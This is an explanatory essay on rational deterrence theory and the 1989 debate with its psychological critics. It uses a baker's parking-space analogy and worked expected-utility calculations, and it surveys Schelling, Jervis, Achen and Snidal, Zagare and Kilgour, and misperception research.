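# The rational deterrence theory debate and its psychological critics

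## What deterrence is and how the 1989 dispute arose

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from doing something they might otherwise do. In international politics, the threat is usually one of war, and the aim is usually to prevent an attack. Rational deterrence theory is an account of when such threats work, developed mostly in the 1950s and 1960s by American strategists. Its central idea is that a state attacks when it expects to do better by attacking than by holding back. A rival that can seriously harm the state can therefore deter it, provided the state believes the rival would do so.

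From the 1970s, a number of political scientists studied the records of actual crises and came to doubt rational deterrence theory. They found leaders who misread warnings, and leaders who convinced themselves that they could win a war they felt they had to fight. In January 1989, the journal *World Politics* ran a symposium in which the theory's defenders and critics debated the matter.

### Threats and a parking space

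In deterrence, one side, the defender, makes a threat to prevent another, the challenger, from overturning the status quo. For example, a baker who owns the one parking space behind her shop might hang a sign there warning that she tows strangers' cars. She is the defender, and a driver looking for somewhere to stop is the challenger. Deterrence works if he reads the sign and drives on because of it. If he had already parked and she threatened to call the tow truck unless he moved, she would be threatening him to make him act. The economist Thomas Schelling named this compellence in *The Art of Commitment* (1966).

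Schelling also pointed out that a threat needs an accompanying assurance. If the baker towed cars from the public street as well, the driver would gain nothing by staying out of the baker's space. Between states, a missing assurance can be dangerous because a government that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first.

On most days, drivers see the baker's sign and don't consider taking the space, so she doesn't have to say anything. This is general deterrence, a standing threat that stops a challenge before anyone makes it. In *General deterrence* (2009), the political scientist Patrick Morgan says it exists when one side would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, but the other side's forces and warnings keep it from going beyond preliminary thoughts of attack. Immediate deterrence is a threat that the defender issues once a particular challenge is under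 way or under consideration. For example, when the sign hasn't fully deterred a driver, who slows down and puts the indicator on, the baker comes to the door with her phone in her hand.

General deterrence is hard to study because nobody counts the cases in which it worked. Morgan quotes two colleagues who called it one of the most important and least systematically studied things in international politics. He accepts part of the blame, since he had meant for years to write more about it.

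If the baker also threatens to tow cars from the florist's space next door, she is practicing extended deterrence, which means using a threat to protect a third party. This threat is harder to make credible because she loses nothing when a stranger takes the florist's space, and the driver may well know it. Schelling began from the same contrast, writing that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

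The Frenchmen doubted the threat's credibility, which is the probability the challenger assigns to the defender carrying it out. They were worried about what Moscow would believe as well as what Washington would do. A bluff can be credible, and a baker who fully intends to call the tow truck has no credibility if no driver believes the threat. The threat also doesn't have to hurt the challenger more than it hurts the defender. Schelling's example was a pedestrian who stops a truck by stepping out in front of it.

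### The calculation

Say the space is worth $10 to the driver, and a tow would leave him $150 worse off than if he had driven on. Call the probability of a tow, as he sees it, *p*. Then parking is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 150 × *p*

to him, and driving on is worth nothing either way. The two come out equal when *p* is 1/16, a little over 6 per cent. If he thinks a tow likelier than that, he drives on. The sum is the expected utility of parking: the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, then added up. (Money stands in for utility here. The theory itself needs only some measure of how much he likes each outcome.)

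Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, define successful deterrence in this way. The challenger's expected utility for attacking, by its own estimates, must be lower than its expected utility for continuing with the status quo. Write *G* for the value of getting what it wants without a fight, *F* for the value of having to fight, and *S* for the value of leaving things as they are. The threat deters when

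*p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *G* < *S*.

For a state, *F* has further estimates inside it, namely the chance of winning and the costs of the war.

A severe enough punishment can make up for low credibility. If a tow cost the driver $990, a one per cent chance of it would make him indifferent. Some nuclear strategists reasoned similarly that the mere possibility of retaliation would restrain an attacker.

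*S* also affects whether a threat deters, which is easy to forget because it was zero for the driver. Suppose he has a child with a badly cut hand, and there is a clinic across the lane. Driving on is now worth, say, minus $500. He will park even if the tow truck is already there, because a certain loss of $150 is better than a loss of $500. The baker's threat doesn't deter him, though it is as severe as before and he fully believes it.

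### Rational reasoning and rational-looking choices

Few drivers would do this arithmetic. More likely, a driver never parks under such signs because his father never did, and he has not thought about it since. But he still drives on, just as he would if he had done the arithmetic.

Stephen Quackenbush, in *Deterrence theory* (2010), distinguishes procedural from instrumental rationality. Procedural rationality concerns whether somebody gathers information, weighs the costs and risks of each option, and then picks the best. Instrumental rationality requires only that someone faced with two outcomes choose the one they prefer. Quackenbush maintains that deterrence theorists assume the second and that critics keep attacking the first. Achen and Snidal argued similarly. They acknowledged disagreeing with each other about whether statesmen often do anything like an expected-utility calculation,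 but held that the theory survives either way so long as behaviour fits the axioms of rational choice. This is usually called as-if rationality, the claim that behaviour can fit a rational model even if nobody consciously does the calculation.

This makes the theory much harder to discredit. If a historian shows that a cabinet muddled its way to a decision, a defender of the theory can reply that the finding concerns only procedure. To prove an action irrational, Quackenbush writes, one would have to show that the actor deliberately chose against his own preferences, given the situation as he saw it, which Quackenbush considers immensely difficult if not impossible. Theorists therefore assume rationality instead of testing it. But a driver who misreads the baker's sign, and parks because he thinks it applies only on Sundays, is also rational in this sense, even though the sign has failed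 to deter him. So the assumption by itself tells the baker very little about whether her sign will work. She also needs to know what drivers want and what they believe.

### The strategists

In *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1979), the political scientist Robert Jervis sorted writing on deterrence into waves. The first followed the atomic bomb. The second, in the 1950s and 1960s, produced most of what people now call deterrence theory, in the work of Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter, Glenn Snyder, Daniel Ellsberg and others.

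One puzzle gave them a lot of trouble. Suppose nuclear war is the worst outcome for both sides. The challenger moves first and can either attack or leave things alone. If it attacks, the defender can concede or fight. Conceding is bad but war is worse, so a rational defender concedes, and a challenger that foresees this attacks. Before the attack, though, the defender wants the challenger to believe it would fight. The baker has the same problem on a small scale. Once a car is in her space, calling the tow truck means an hour's wait and an argument in front of the customers, so she may prefer to let it go, and a driver who knows her well will park there.

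One way out is to remove the option to concede. Schelling compared this to burning the bridge behind you. His example was Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader on Taiwan, who put many of his best troops on the island of Quemoy, close to the Communist mainland. The troops could hardly have evacuated under fire, so if the Communists attacked, they would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them. The baker might sign a contract with a towing firm that patrols the lane and does not let her cancel a tow.

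The strategists' other answer was that the defender could threaten to raise the risk of a war nobody intends, rather than threaten to go to war deliberately. A sane government might really carry out such a threat. Quackenbush is unpersuaded because the idea depends on accidental war being a real possibility. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined the evidence on July 1914, the standard example, and found little basis for the claim that events had slipped out of control. Quackenbush favours an alternative in which a threat is credible when the defender would rather fight than give way, which varies from state to state.

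Schelling knew that a reputation for cool reason can be a handicap. He recounted how Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin. Schelling granted that such displays can work, but he still wanted something "a little less idiosyncratic for 50 billion dollars a year" of defence spending.

The strategists had not left out human character, and their books are full of historical episodes. The problem was how they used these episodes, because a writer who knows how an event ended can easily tell it as a series of sensible moves. Achen and Snidal, who were on the strategists' side, acknowledged this danger. They wrote that detailed case studies provide a check on it, and that scholars such as Schelling had not attempted any.

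### The case studies

Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) examined American efforts at deterrence case by case, including Berlin, Quemoy and the Eisenhower administration's policies in the Middle East. It was the first use of George's method of asking the same set of questions about each case, and Jack Levy, in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, thinks it is probably still the best illustration of that method. George and Smoke wanted to know when a government should use deterrence, and a strategist could have accepted some of their conclusions. For instance, they proposed that a challenger almost never acts unless it believes it can calculate and control the risks. Achen and Snidal later said they could not see how propositions of this kind challenged a rational model, and they have a point about this one.

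In an interview with War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*, Jervis traced his dissertation topic to a conference on deterrence at Berkeley in about 1964 and to the dispute at the time between two views of the Cold War. According to one, conflict comes from aggressors who doubt the defender's resolve, and according to the other, it comes from frightened states that mistake each other's defensive moves for aggression. Jervis wanted to know what lay behind such political disputes. His interest in how states send signals led him to read widely in social psychology, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), and he went on to write *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). The profile *Robert Jervis* gives the book's central message as that decision makers tend to see what they expect to see. If so, a challenger can misread a defender's signals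 even when the defender does everything the strategists recommended.

By 1979 Jervis was calling this research a third wave. He thought deterrence theory was the most important American theory of international relations because it explained so much with so little. But he also argued that nobody had established where it stopped applying, that it offered no guidance on changing an adversary's motives, and that it left out rewards.

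The criticism grew stronger over the next few years. Richard Ned Lebow's *Between Peace and War* (1981) examined international crises and found that challengers often acted without good evidence that the defender was weak or irresolute. Jervis, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein then published *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), with chapters on how Egypt and Israel saw each other and on the Falklands war. George and Smoke had mainly asked whether governments were using deterrence well, but Lebow and Stein were coming to think that deterrence theory was wrong about why states attack, a claim the theory's defenders felt they had to answer.

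### The symposium of January 1989

Achen and Snidal opened the symposium by arguing that the case studies had not refuted rational deterrence theory because their procedures were too biased to serve as tests. George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, replied that a deductive theory that cannot predict the outcome of individual cases contributes very little to understanding what deterrence can and cannot do as an instrument of policy. Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, went furthest, arguing that real challengers seldom resemble the gain-seeking, domestically unconstrained ones that deterrence theorists assume. Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence* (1989), took a position in between, arguing that many case-study findings contradict the second-wave strategists but fit some other rational theory, while many others are inconsistent with the assumption of rationality.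 George Downs, in *The Rational Deterrence Debate* (1989), argued that the two camps needed each other, because the theory will not describe the world until somebody deals with the biases that case studies reveal, and the psychologists will struggle to trace how those biases affect strategy without some kind of formal model.

The two camps were closer on some points than their tone suggests. Achen and Snidal called case studies essential to building theory, and George and Smoke granted that the pair had raised an important question about how deductive and empirical work should fit together. The dispute was also political. Deterrence was central to American foreign policy, and Jervis warned that many arguments that look abstract or historical, such as the one over whether Khrushchev was rational to put missiles in Cuba, are influenced a good deal by the political preferences of the people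 making them.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as evidence. One question is whether a leader's bad reasoning counts against the theory if he still did what a good reasoner would have done. Another is whether a collection of crises can show how well threats work, since a crisis happens only when somebody has already decided that a threat might be worth testing.

They also disagree about why wars start. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, though each was the weaker side. One question is whether their leaders saw an opportunity or were trying to escape a situation they could no longer tolerate. Another is whether leaders' mistakes cancel out or tend to lead to war, and whether the stress of a crisis makes those mistakes worse. A threat may also frighten a rival into the attack it was meant to prevent, which raises the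 question of whether reassurance would have worked better.

The driver who parked in front of a tow truck because his child was injured is a difficult case for both sides. A defender of the theory can include his desperation in the value he placed on driving on, so that the inequality holds. A critic will ask how that would have helped the baker, who could not have learned of his desperation from her own sign and had no reason to ask about it. Misperception raises the same difficulty, since a theorist can always add a leader's mistaken beliefs to the model once the war has started, but it is less clear whether anyone could have added them beforehand.

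## The case for rational deterrence theory

The value of a war depends on what it costs and who wins it, so a government thinking of attacking its neighbour must estimate both, whereas the driver considering a parking space faced a fixed price for a tow. Putting the government's own estimates into Achen and Snidal's inequality gives the full model.

### The challenger's sum

Suppose the prize is a border province. Let *V* be what the province is worth to the challenger, *q* the chance that the defender resists, *p* the chance that the challenger wins if it does, *c* the cost of the war and *S* the value of leaving things alone. (In the driver's sum, *p* was the chance of a tow. Here *q* does that job and measures the credibility of the threat.) The challenger attacks if

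(1 − *q*)*V* + *q*(*pV* − *c*) > *S*.

The first term covers the case in which the defender gives way, and the second the case in which it fights.

Now let *V* = 100, *p* = 0.4, *c* = 60 and *S* = 0. A war is worth 40 − 60 = −20 to the challenger, so attacking is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 100 − 120*q*. This is zero when *q* is about 0.83, so a threat deters only if *q* is higher than that. Even a challenger that thought the defender three times as likely to fight as to give way (*q* = 0.75) would attack, because it would gain 100 from an unopposed victory and lose only 20 in a war.

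Changing one number at a time moves the threshold.

| Change from the base numbers | Value of attacking | The threat deters once *q* passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 − 120*q* | 0.83 |
| War costs 100 | 100 − 160*q* | 0.63 |
| Chance of winning is 0.2 | 100 − 140*q* | 0.71 |
| Province is worth 50 | 50 − 90*q* | 0.56 |
| Status quo is worth 40 | 100 − 120*q* | 0.50 |
| Chance of winning is 0.7 | 100 − 90*q* | No value of *q* is enough |

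In the last row the challenger prefers war to the status quo, so it doesn't matter how firmly it believes the threat. The same is true if *S* drops below −20, as it does for the driver with the injured child and for the challengers whom Lebow and Stein describe as acting from need.

In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) trace much of this thinking to a model of blackmail that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1959. Ellsberg called the threshold the critical risk, the highest risk of conflict a player will tolerate before backing off. A defender can therefore try to lower the challenger's critical risk, for instance by making war worse for the challenger, or to raise *q*.

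Raising *q* is difficult because it depends on the challenger's guess about the defender's preferences. The challenger doesn't know how much the defender minds losing the province or how much it fears a war. Achen and Snidal treat the challenger as assigning probabilities to the kinds of government it might face. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the defender would rather fight than give way, *q* is 0.6, and the challenger attacks.

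The model also implies that a defender whose threat is almost credible enough to deter an attack is more likely to end up at war than one whose threat is hardly believed. Suppose the challenger estimates *q* accurately. If *q* is 0.2, it attacks and usually gets the province without a fight. If *q* is 0.8, it still attacks, and war follows four times in five. If *q* is 0.85, it does not attack.

Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, turned this model into a statistical one. They added to each side's utilities a component only that side can observe, so that the chance of an attack changes gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. They fitted the model to existing data on crises in which one state threatened another state's ally or protégé. Much as the worked example would suggest, the likelihood of war did not simply rise or fall as many of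 the variables increased. The model matched over 96 per cent of the potential attackers' choices and over 93 per cent of the crisis outcomes. Matching the crises used to estimate a model is easier than forecasting new ones, and a leader might respond to the balance of forces without calculating anything. Still, military forces, alliances and trade all appeared to influence decisions, and a calculating challenger would consider all three.

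### What its defenders like about it

The model needs five quantities and one rule, and the same inequality applies to Berlin in 1948 and to an invented province. Achen and Snidal thought the theory's power was conceptual rather than mathematical and came from its consistency with "a set of simple first principles". Amadae's *Deterrence* (2015), a critical history of how such reasoning influenced American nuclear policy, opens with that passage.

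The theory also predicts how changes in circumstances will affect the likelihood of an attack. If the defender's forces grow and nothing else changes, attacks should become less likely, and if the prize becomes more valuable, they should become more likely. A government might try to change each of the variables, which helps explain why officials were interested. Achen and Snidal credited the theory with influencing American policy from the basing of bombers in the 1950s to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme, in the 1980s.

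Jervis pointed out that if the theory changed what governments did, it can't have explained what they were doing before. But the strategists mostly advised defenders, while the theory's inequality describes challengers, who may have been weighing costs and risks long before anybody wrote it down.

Achen and Snidal acknowledged that the theory was unfinished. The game theorist Harrison Wagner had told them that "the rational theory of deterrence" didn't exist, because nobody had a fully satisfactory version of the game in which each side is unsure of the other's preferences. They replied that people could believe Newton's laws before physicists understood gravitation, and that the main conclusions of a proper theory of deterrence were similarly foreseeable. The comparison is generous to deterrence theory, since Newton's laws had already predicted the planets' motions very accurately.

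### Billiard players and prime ministers

The inequality can predict a cabinet's behaviour even if the cabinet does no algebra. Achen and Snidal drew this as-if defence from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that an assumption should be judged by the accuracy of its predictions, not by its realism. Friedman and Leonard Savage had earlier given the example of an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the angles and forces, though he may know no physics.

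The example is persuasive because we know the billiard player acquired his skill by taking thousands of shots and watching where each ball went. Jervis objected that statesmen act in a much more complex realm, deal with far fewer instances and rarely get clear feedback. A prime minister may face one or two decisions about war in her career. If one of her threats seems to work, she may never learn whether the other side had meant to attack.

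Economists have a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to learn. Firms that misjudge their markets go bankrupt, so the survivors look as though they had calculated well. Jervis was wary of applying this to states, because useful traits don't automatically appear, useless ones can survive, and much depends on how harsh the competition is. When a government blunders into a war, the state usually survives, and later governments may learn the wrong lesson from the war.

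Neither objection refutes the as-if claim. A leader with poor feedback might still respond sensibly to an obvious difference in strength, and that may be enough for the theory to hold when the numbers are far from the threshold. The theory is much harder to defend when *q* is near 0.8 and a small mistake can make the difference between peace and war. Anyone who appeals to Friedman has also accepted prediction as the test, and so has to show that challengers do hold back when attacking has the lower expected payoff.

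### Why would anyone carry out the threat?

The calculations so far have taken *q* as given, so they don't explain why a defender would fight once attacked, a question that has long puzzled strategists. Suppose the defender would lose 50 by giving up the province and 80 by going to war. A challenger that knows these figures expects the defender to give way, so it sets *q* at zero and values an attack at the full 100.

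The difficulty is extreme with nuclear weapons. Amadae points out that a nation would have to keep its promise to destroy the other only after deterrence had failed, when doing so would serve no purpose except to kill innocent people. In Amadae's account, strategists who found such a promise unbelievable pushed for plans to fight and win a nuclear war, since retaliation could then have a military purpose, and in 1980 President Carter signed a directive along those lines.

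*Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, by Kroon, gives two reasons a philosopher might doubt that a rational agent could even be willing to retaliate in this way. First, if the agent cares most about survival, retaliation defeats its own ends. Second, senseless revenge may not be an end that a rational agent can have. The second reason requires a richer idea of rationality than deterrence theorists use. They allow an actor any preferences, so they could simply assume that the defender wants revenge, but they would then need some reason to think that real governments do.

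Many strategists pictured the nuclear rivalry as a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two teenagers drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side either cooperates by leaving the status quo alone or defects by trying to overturn it. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's ranking first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | Status quo (3, 3) | B wins (2, 4) |
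| **A defects** | A wins (4, 2) | Conflict (1, 1) |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. The status quo is not an equilibrium, because if B is going to cooperate, A can defect and get its best outcome instead of its second best, and the same is true for B. The two equilibria in the table are the corners where one side wins and the other gives in. There is a third in which both sides choose at random, but if we treat the ranks as utilities, each side then defects half the time and a quarter of all encounters end in war, which looks nothing like the Cold War.

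Zagare concludes in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that the strategists could explain the long peace between the superpowers only by assuming that a state is rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring others. Achen made much the same observation in 1987, two years before he defended the theory in *World Politics*. He wrote that rational deterrence theory "necessarily assumes that nations are not always self-interestedly rational."

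### Ways to make a threat believable

The strategists knew from the start that threats are inherently implausible because they are usually costly or irrational to carry out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture that Ellsberg gave in March 1959 and RAND reprinted in 1968, begins with this problem and lists four remedies: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational.

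Suppose the defender publicly swears to hold the province and would forfeit another 40 in standing by breaking its word. It would now lose 90 by giving way and still lose 80 by fighting, so it fights, and the challenger can work this out in advance. Signorino and Tarar's finding that democracies were more likely to fight for the states they protected is consistent with this, since an elected leader may lose more support at home by backing down.

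Schelling thought hardest about how a side can bind itself, for example by burning a bridge. He borrowed the principle from accident law, in which the party that had the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision is responsible for it. When both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges things to its liking and leaves the other the last clear chance to avoid it. Schelling found the same idea in Xenophon, the Greek commander, who placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to discourage an attack, but left the enemy a way out when he had to charge a hill.

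Quackenbush objects in *Deterrence theory* that such a commitment is a Nash equilibrium that depends on a threat of irrational action, because if the attack came anyway, the defender's only rational response would still be to concede. This is a good objection to a purely verbal commitment, but it has much less force when soldiers have a real ravine behind them, because they cannot later choose to retreat. Governments, however, can rarely make retreat impossible. Schelling expected that the Soviets would count on the Americans to think it over and give them what his children called "one more chance".

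Schelling also proposed threatening a risk of war instead of war itself. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where one of them might slip.

Suppose a nuclear war is worth −1,000 to each side and losing an ally is worth −200 to the defender. The defender would never choose war outright, but it might order an alert that carried a one-in-ten chance of war if it expected the attacker to pull back rather than sit through a second alert. The defender's expected loss from the alert is 100, half its loss from giving in. The attacker faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 and, at best, a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 100, so it does better by not attacking. The defender's choice is rational at every step,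 and Robert Powell later proved formally that an equilibrium of this type can exist.

Quackenbush's objection about July 1914 is weaker than it looks. It removes the best example of an accidental war but doesn't show that one can't happen, and even a small chance of one is enough to deter a challenger facing nuclear weapons.

Ellsberg's remaining remedy, the fourth, is to appear irrational. Besides Khrushchev's rockets, Schelling's examples included a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, whom the London police leave alone because they believe he would blow up himself and anyone near him if they tried to arrest him. But a theorist who relies on such beliefs no longer explains deterrence by the rationality of both sides, and a government that has to look responsible can't keep appearing irrational for long.

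### Perfect deterrence theory

Zagare and Kilgour think the strategists caused the problem themselves by assuming that conflict is always the worst outcome for everybody. In their alternative, perfect deterrence theory, which Quackenbush favours, a threat is credible if the state making it would rather fight than give way. If our defender would lose 30 in a war instead of 80, it would fight for a province worth 50 without first having to cut off its own retreat.

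*Double Deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) explains that "perfect" in the theory's name refers to the game theorist Reinhard Selten's standard of perfectness, not to how well deterrence works. By that standard, a strategy must be rational at every point where a player might have to choose, including points that the players never reach. A threat that nobody would want to carry out fails this test.

Zagare and Kilgour separate credibility from capability. A threat is capable if the challenger would prefer the status quo to having the defender carry it out. With the base numbers, the defender's threat is capable, since −20 is less than 0. When the challenger's chance of winning is 0.7, it isn't, and then deterrence must fail. (Credibility in their simplest games is all or nothing, so *q* is either 1 or 0. When the challenger is unsure which sort of defender it faces, *q* is again a probability.)

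In one game-theoretic model of deterrence, the challenger first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger backs down or holds firm. Suppose conflict is the worst outcome for both. The challenger would then back down if the defender resisted, so the defender would resist. Expecting this, the challenger makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds even though the defender would never willingly go to war. But if the challenger would rather fight than back down, it makes the demand and the defender concedes. Whether a threat works can therefore depend on the resolve of the side being threatened, which Zagare complains the strategists mostly neglected.

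Theorists who take the wish to attack for granted have also neglected the value of the status quo. Zagare quotes Jervis's remark that theorists who look only at power cannot explain why the United States "did not conquer Canada sometime in the past hundred years." The obvious answer is that the United States was content with the status quo. Achen and Snidal's inequality allows for this, since a high enough *S* makes any threat unnecessary.

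The two versions of the theory disagree most about the cost of war. If war is always the worst outcome, making it costlier can only strengthen deterrence, so some theorists have argued for letting nuclear weapons spread to selected states. Kenneth Waltz argued in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would all but eliminate the possibility of all-out war between Iran and Israel. Zagare and Kilgour reply that a costlier war also makes a defender less willing to fight, especially on someone else's behalf. The base numbers illustrate how this can weaken deterrence. With *c* at 60 and *q* at 0.9, attacking is worth −8 and the challenger holds back. If *c* rises to 100 and the defender's own fear of war lowers *q* to 0.5, attacking is worth 20. Zagare therefore favours a small arsenal that is destructive enough to deter but not so destructive that nobody believes its owner would use it.

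There is some evidence for the theory, much of it from Quackenbush and others who favour it. Paul Senese and Quackenbush examined 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992. They expected imposed settlements to last longer than negotiated ones, because only one side would need deterring afterwards. Imposed settlements did last longer, even after allowing for relative strength and for how decisive the outcome had been. In a later study, Quackenbush tested the predictions of one of the games directly, for which he had to construct measures of what each state wanted. He found that the record generally supported the predictions.

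Rational deterrence theory makes a threat's credibility depend on a preference that outsiders can't observe, so anyone who uses the theory has to estimate it. Vesna Danilovic offered one way to do this. She found that a state's interests in a region predicted the outcome of deterrence much better than the bargaining tactics that Schelling and others had recommended. A defender can make a fair guess at a rival's interests by looking at its trade and borders. But the challenger acts on its own view of the defender, and Jervis argued that rational theories take such beliefs as given and that only empirical research can supply them.

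## How ordinary errors of judgement make threats fail

Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that a threat or warning influences people only as they perceive it, which may differ from what the sender meant. He gives the example of President Theodore Roosevelt, who wanted Britain to restrain Japan during its political dispute with the United States in 1907 and 1908. Roosevelt tried to win British help by making the situation look tense, but the British thought Washington needed a warning more than Tokyo did, and his efforts made them less willing to help.

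Governments that make threats seldom check how their adversaries understand them. According to Jervis, statesmen know that other governments' intentions are hard to judge but generally think their own are clear, especially when they have no plans to expand. He remarks that one would expect every government to have an office for working out how its adversaries see the world, and he thinks many policies fail because governments don't do this work.

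Many of these mistakes come from unmotivated bias, which results from how people process information, regardless of what they want to be true. The driver who thought the baker's sign applied only on Sundays made this kind of error if he simply misread it. He would correct it if she pointed it out. A motivated bias, which comes from a need to believe something, would be harder to correct.

Such errors can affect the cost of war (*c*), the credibility of the threat (*q*) or the value of the status quo (*S*) in the challenger's calculation. Costs are usually easier to judge than credibility, but Roosevelt once misjudged even those. He threatened to send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions believed that American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans.

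### Fitting new evidence to old beliefs

The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some of which had the wrong colours, such as red spades. People needed a longer look to identify these cards, and sometimes took them for normal ones at first. Once they had recognised one, they spotted others much faster. Jervis (1968) cites this experiment in *Hypotheses on Misperception* to support his view that decision makers tend to see what they expect to see.

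In 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would have started out on the same course, and the invasion took both countries by surprise.

This bias makes a challenger change *q* too little. Suppose the challenger in the earlier example thinks the defender is weak and starts with *q* at 0.6. The defender then moves troops to the border, which would lead an impartial observer to raise *q* to 0.9, at which attacking is worth −8. But the challenger suspects a bluff and raises *q* only to 0.7, so attacking seems worth 16. The same bias protects a defender with a reputation for toughness, because the challenger will tend to overlook signs of weakness.

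Jervis also proposed that people can more easily absorb contradictory information without changing their minds if it arrives bit by bit. If so, a defender that builds up its forces slowly may never prompt the challenger to reconsider.

### Overconfidence

When people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer to a factual question, the range contains it only about 75 per cent of the time. Jervis takes this figure from research published in 1977 by Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues. He also cites a finding that people with a little clinical training made more errors in judging others' psychological states than before, because they wrongly thought they could now detect all sorts of unusual conditions.

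If leaders are similarly overconfident about each other, they will treat what is likely as nearly certain, which pushes *q* towards 0 or 1. With the base numbers, this can help the defender. A challenger that has good reason to set *q* at 0.75 should attack, but if it rounds *q* up to 0.95, it holds back. The danger is greater when the defender relies on a terrible punishment that it probably won't carry out. If war would cost the challenger 200 instead of 60, any *q* above about 0.38 should deter it. A challenger with good reason to set *q* at 0.45 should hold back, but if it rounds *q* down to 0.2, attacking seems worth 48.

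A defender can also be overconfident about its ability to send signals. In early 1965, American officials discussed which troops to send to Vietnam first. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, argued against the Marines because their tanks and other heavy equipment would suggest that the Americans meant to stay. He preferred an airborne brigade, whose lighter equipment would signal to Hanoi that the United States would leave if the two sides reached a settlement. Jervis considers such messages too subtle for the other side to understand when it expects something different. He does not say how Hanoi interpreted the troops that arrived, so the example is better evidence of the planners' confidence than of its consequences. He advises leaving a large margin for error. For example, a defender that needs *q* to be above 0.83 should not be satisfied with an estimate of 0.85.

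### Seeing a plan behind every act

In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's actions reflected official policy. Jervis describes this as part of a general tendency to see other actors as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are.

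He cites no experiment for this, but his explanation is plausible. Officials see the arguments and misunderstandings behind their own government's policies but only the results of another government's. He also notes that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to think the other party was more disciplined.

The error mainly lowers the challenger's estimate of *S*, the value of leaving things alone. A challenger that mistakes a stray provocation for the first step in a plan will think leaving things alone is worse than it is. If its estimate of *S* falls from 0 to −30, below the −20 that a war is worth, no threat will deter the challenger, even though an opponent that seems disciplined may also seem more likely to carry out its threats.

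### Assuming that peaceful aims are obvious

In the autumn of 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea, Washington wanted China to stay out of the war, but China entered it. American leaders had no intention of threatening China and thought that everyone could see this. Jervis writes that they did not realize the Chinese feared an American conquest of North Korea would endanger China.

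A threat can also fail because the defender overestimates the challenger's *S*. Suppose the challenger sets *q* at 0.85, so that attacking is worth −2. A defender that thinks *S* is 0 will expect its threat to work. But if the challenger expects peace to leave it at −10, it prefers to attack, and *q* would have to exceed 0.92 to deter it.

Defenders can overestimate *q* in the same way. Before the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders thought the Soviets understood that the United States would not tolerate missiles in Cuba, so they saw no need to try hard to deter them. According to Jervis, they failed to realise that placing missiles there did not look risky to the Soviets.

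The evidence for this error again comes from history. Jervis cites George Quester's study of the first eighteen months of the Second World War, when Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit their bombing. Each side knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly believed that these were equally clear to the enemy. When both sides in a dispute make this mistake, each can take the other's precautions for aggression, as in Jervis's spiral model.

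### Learning too much from the last war

Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed ambiguous pictures to police students and found that advanced students saw more violence in them than beginners. Jervis adds that nobody can say which group saw the pictures more accurately, but the experiment suggests that people tend to see what their experience has prepared them for.

Jervis reversed George Santayana's maxim when he wrote, "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." Norway had stayed out of the First World War while favouring the Allies, which made Norwegians confident that they could stay out of the next one, although the two situations differed in vital respects. The German invasion proved them wrong, and the memory of it helped persuade Norway to join NATO.

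A challenger that makes this error will set *q* too low for its next opponent if the last one gave way, and too high if the last one fought. Norway was a possible victim rather than a challenger, and it underestimated the chance that anybody would attack it. A government that makes this mistake has little reason to issue a threat.

### When a mistake changes nothing

A historian who finds that a leader misjudged an opponent still has to show that the mistake mattered. The political scientist Arthur Stein (not Janice Gross Stein, Lebow's co-author) argued in 1982 that misperception matters only when correct beliefs would have changed the choice. He expanded the argument in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990).

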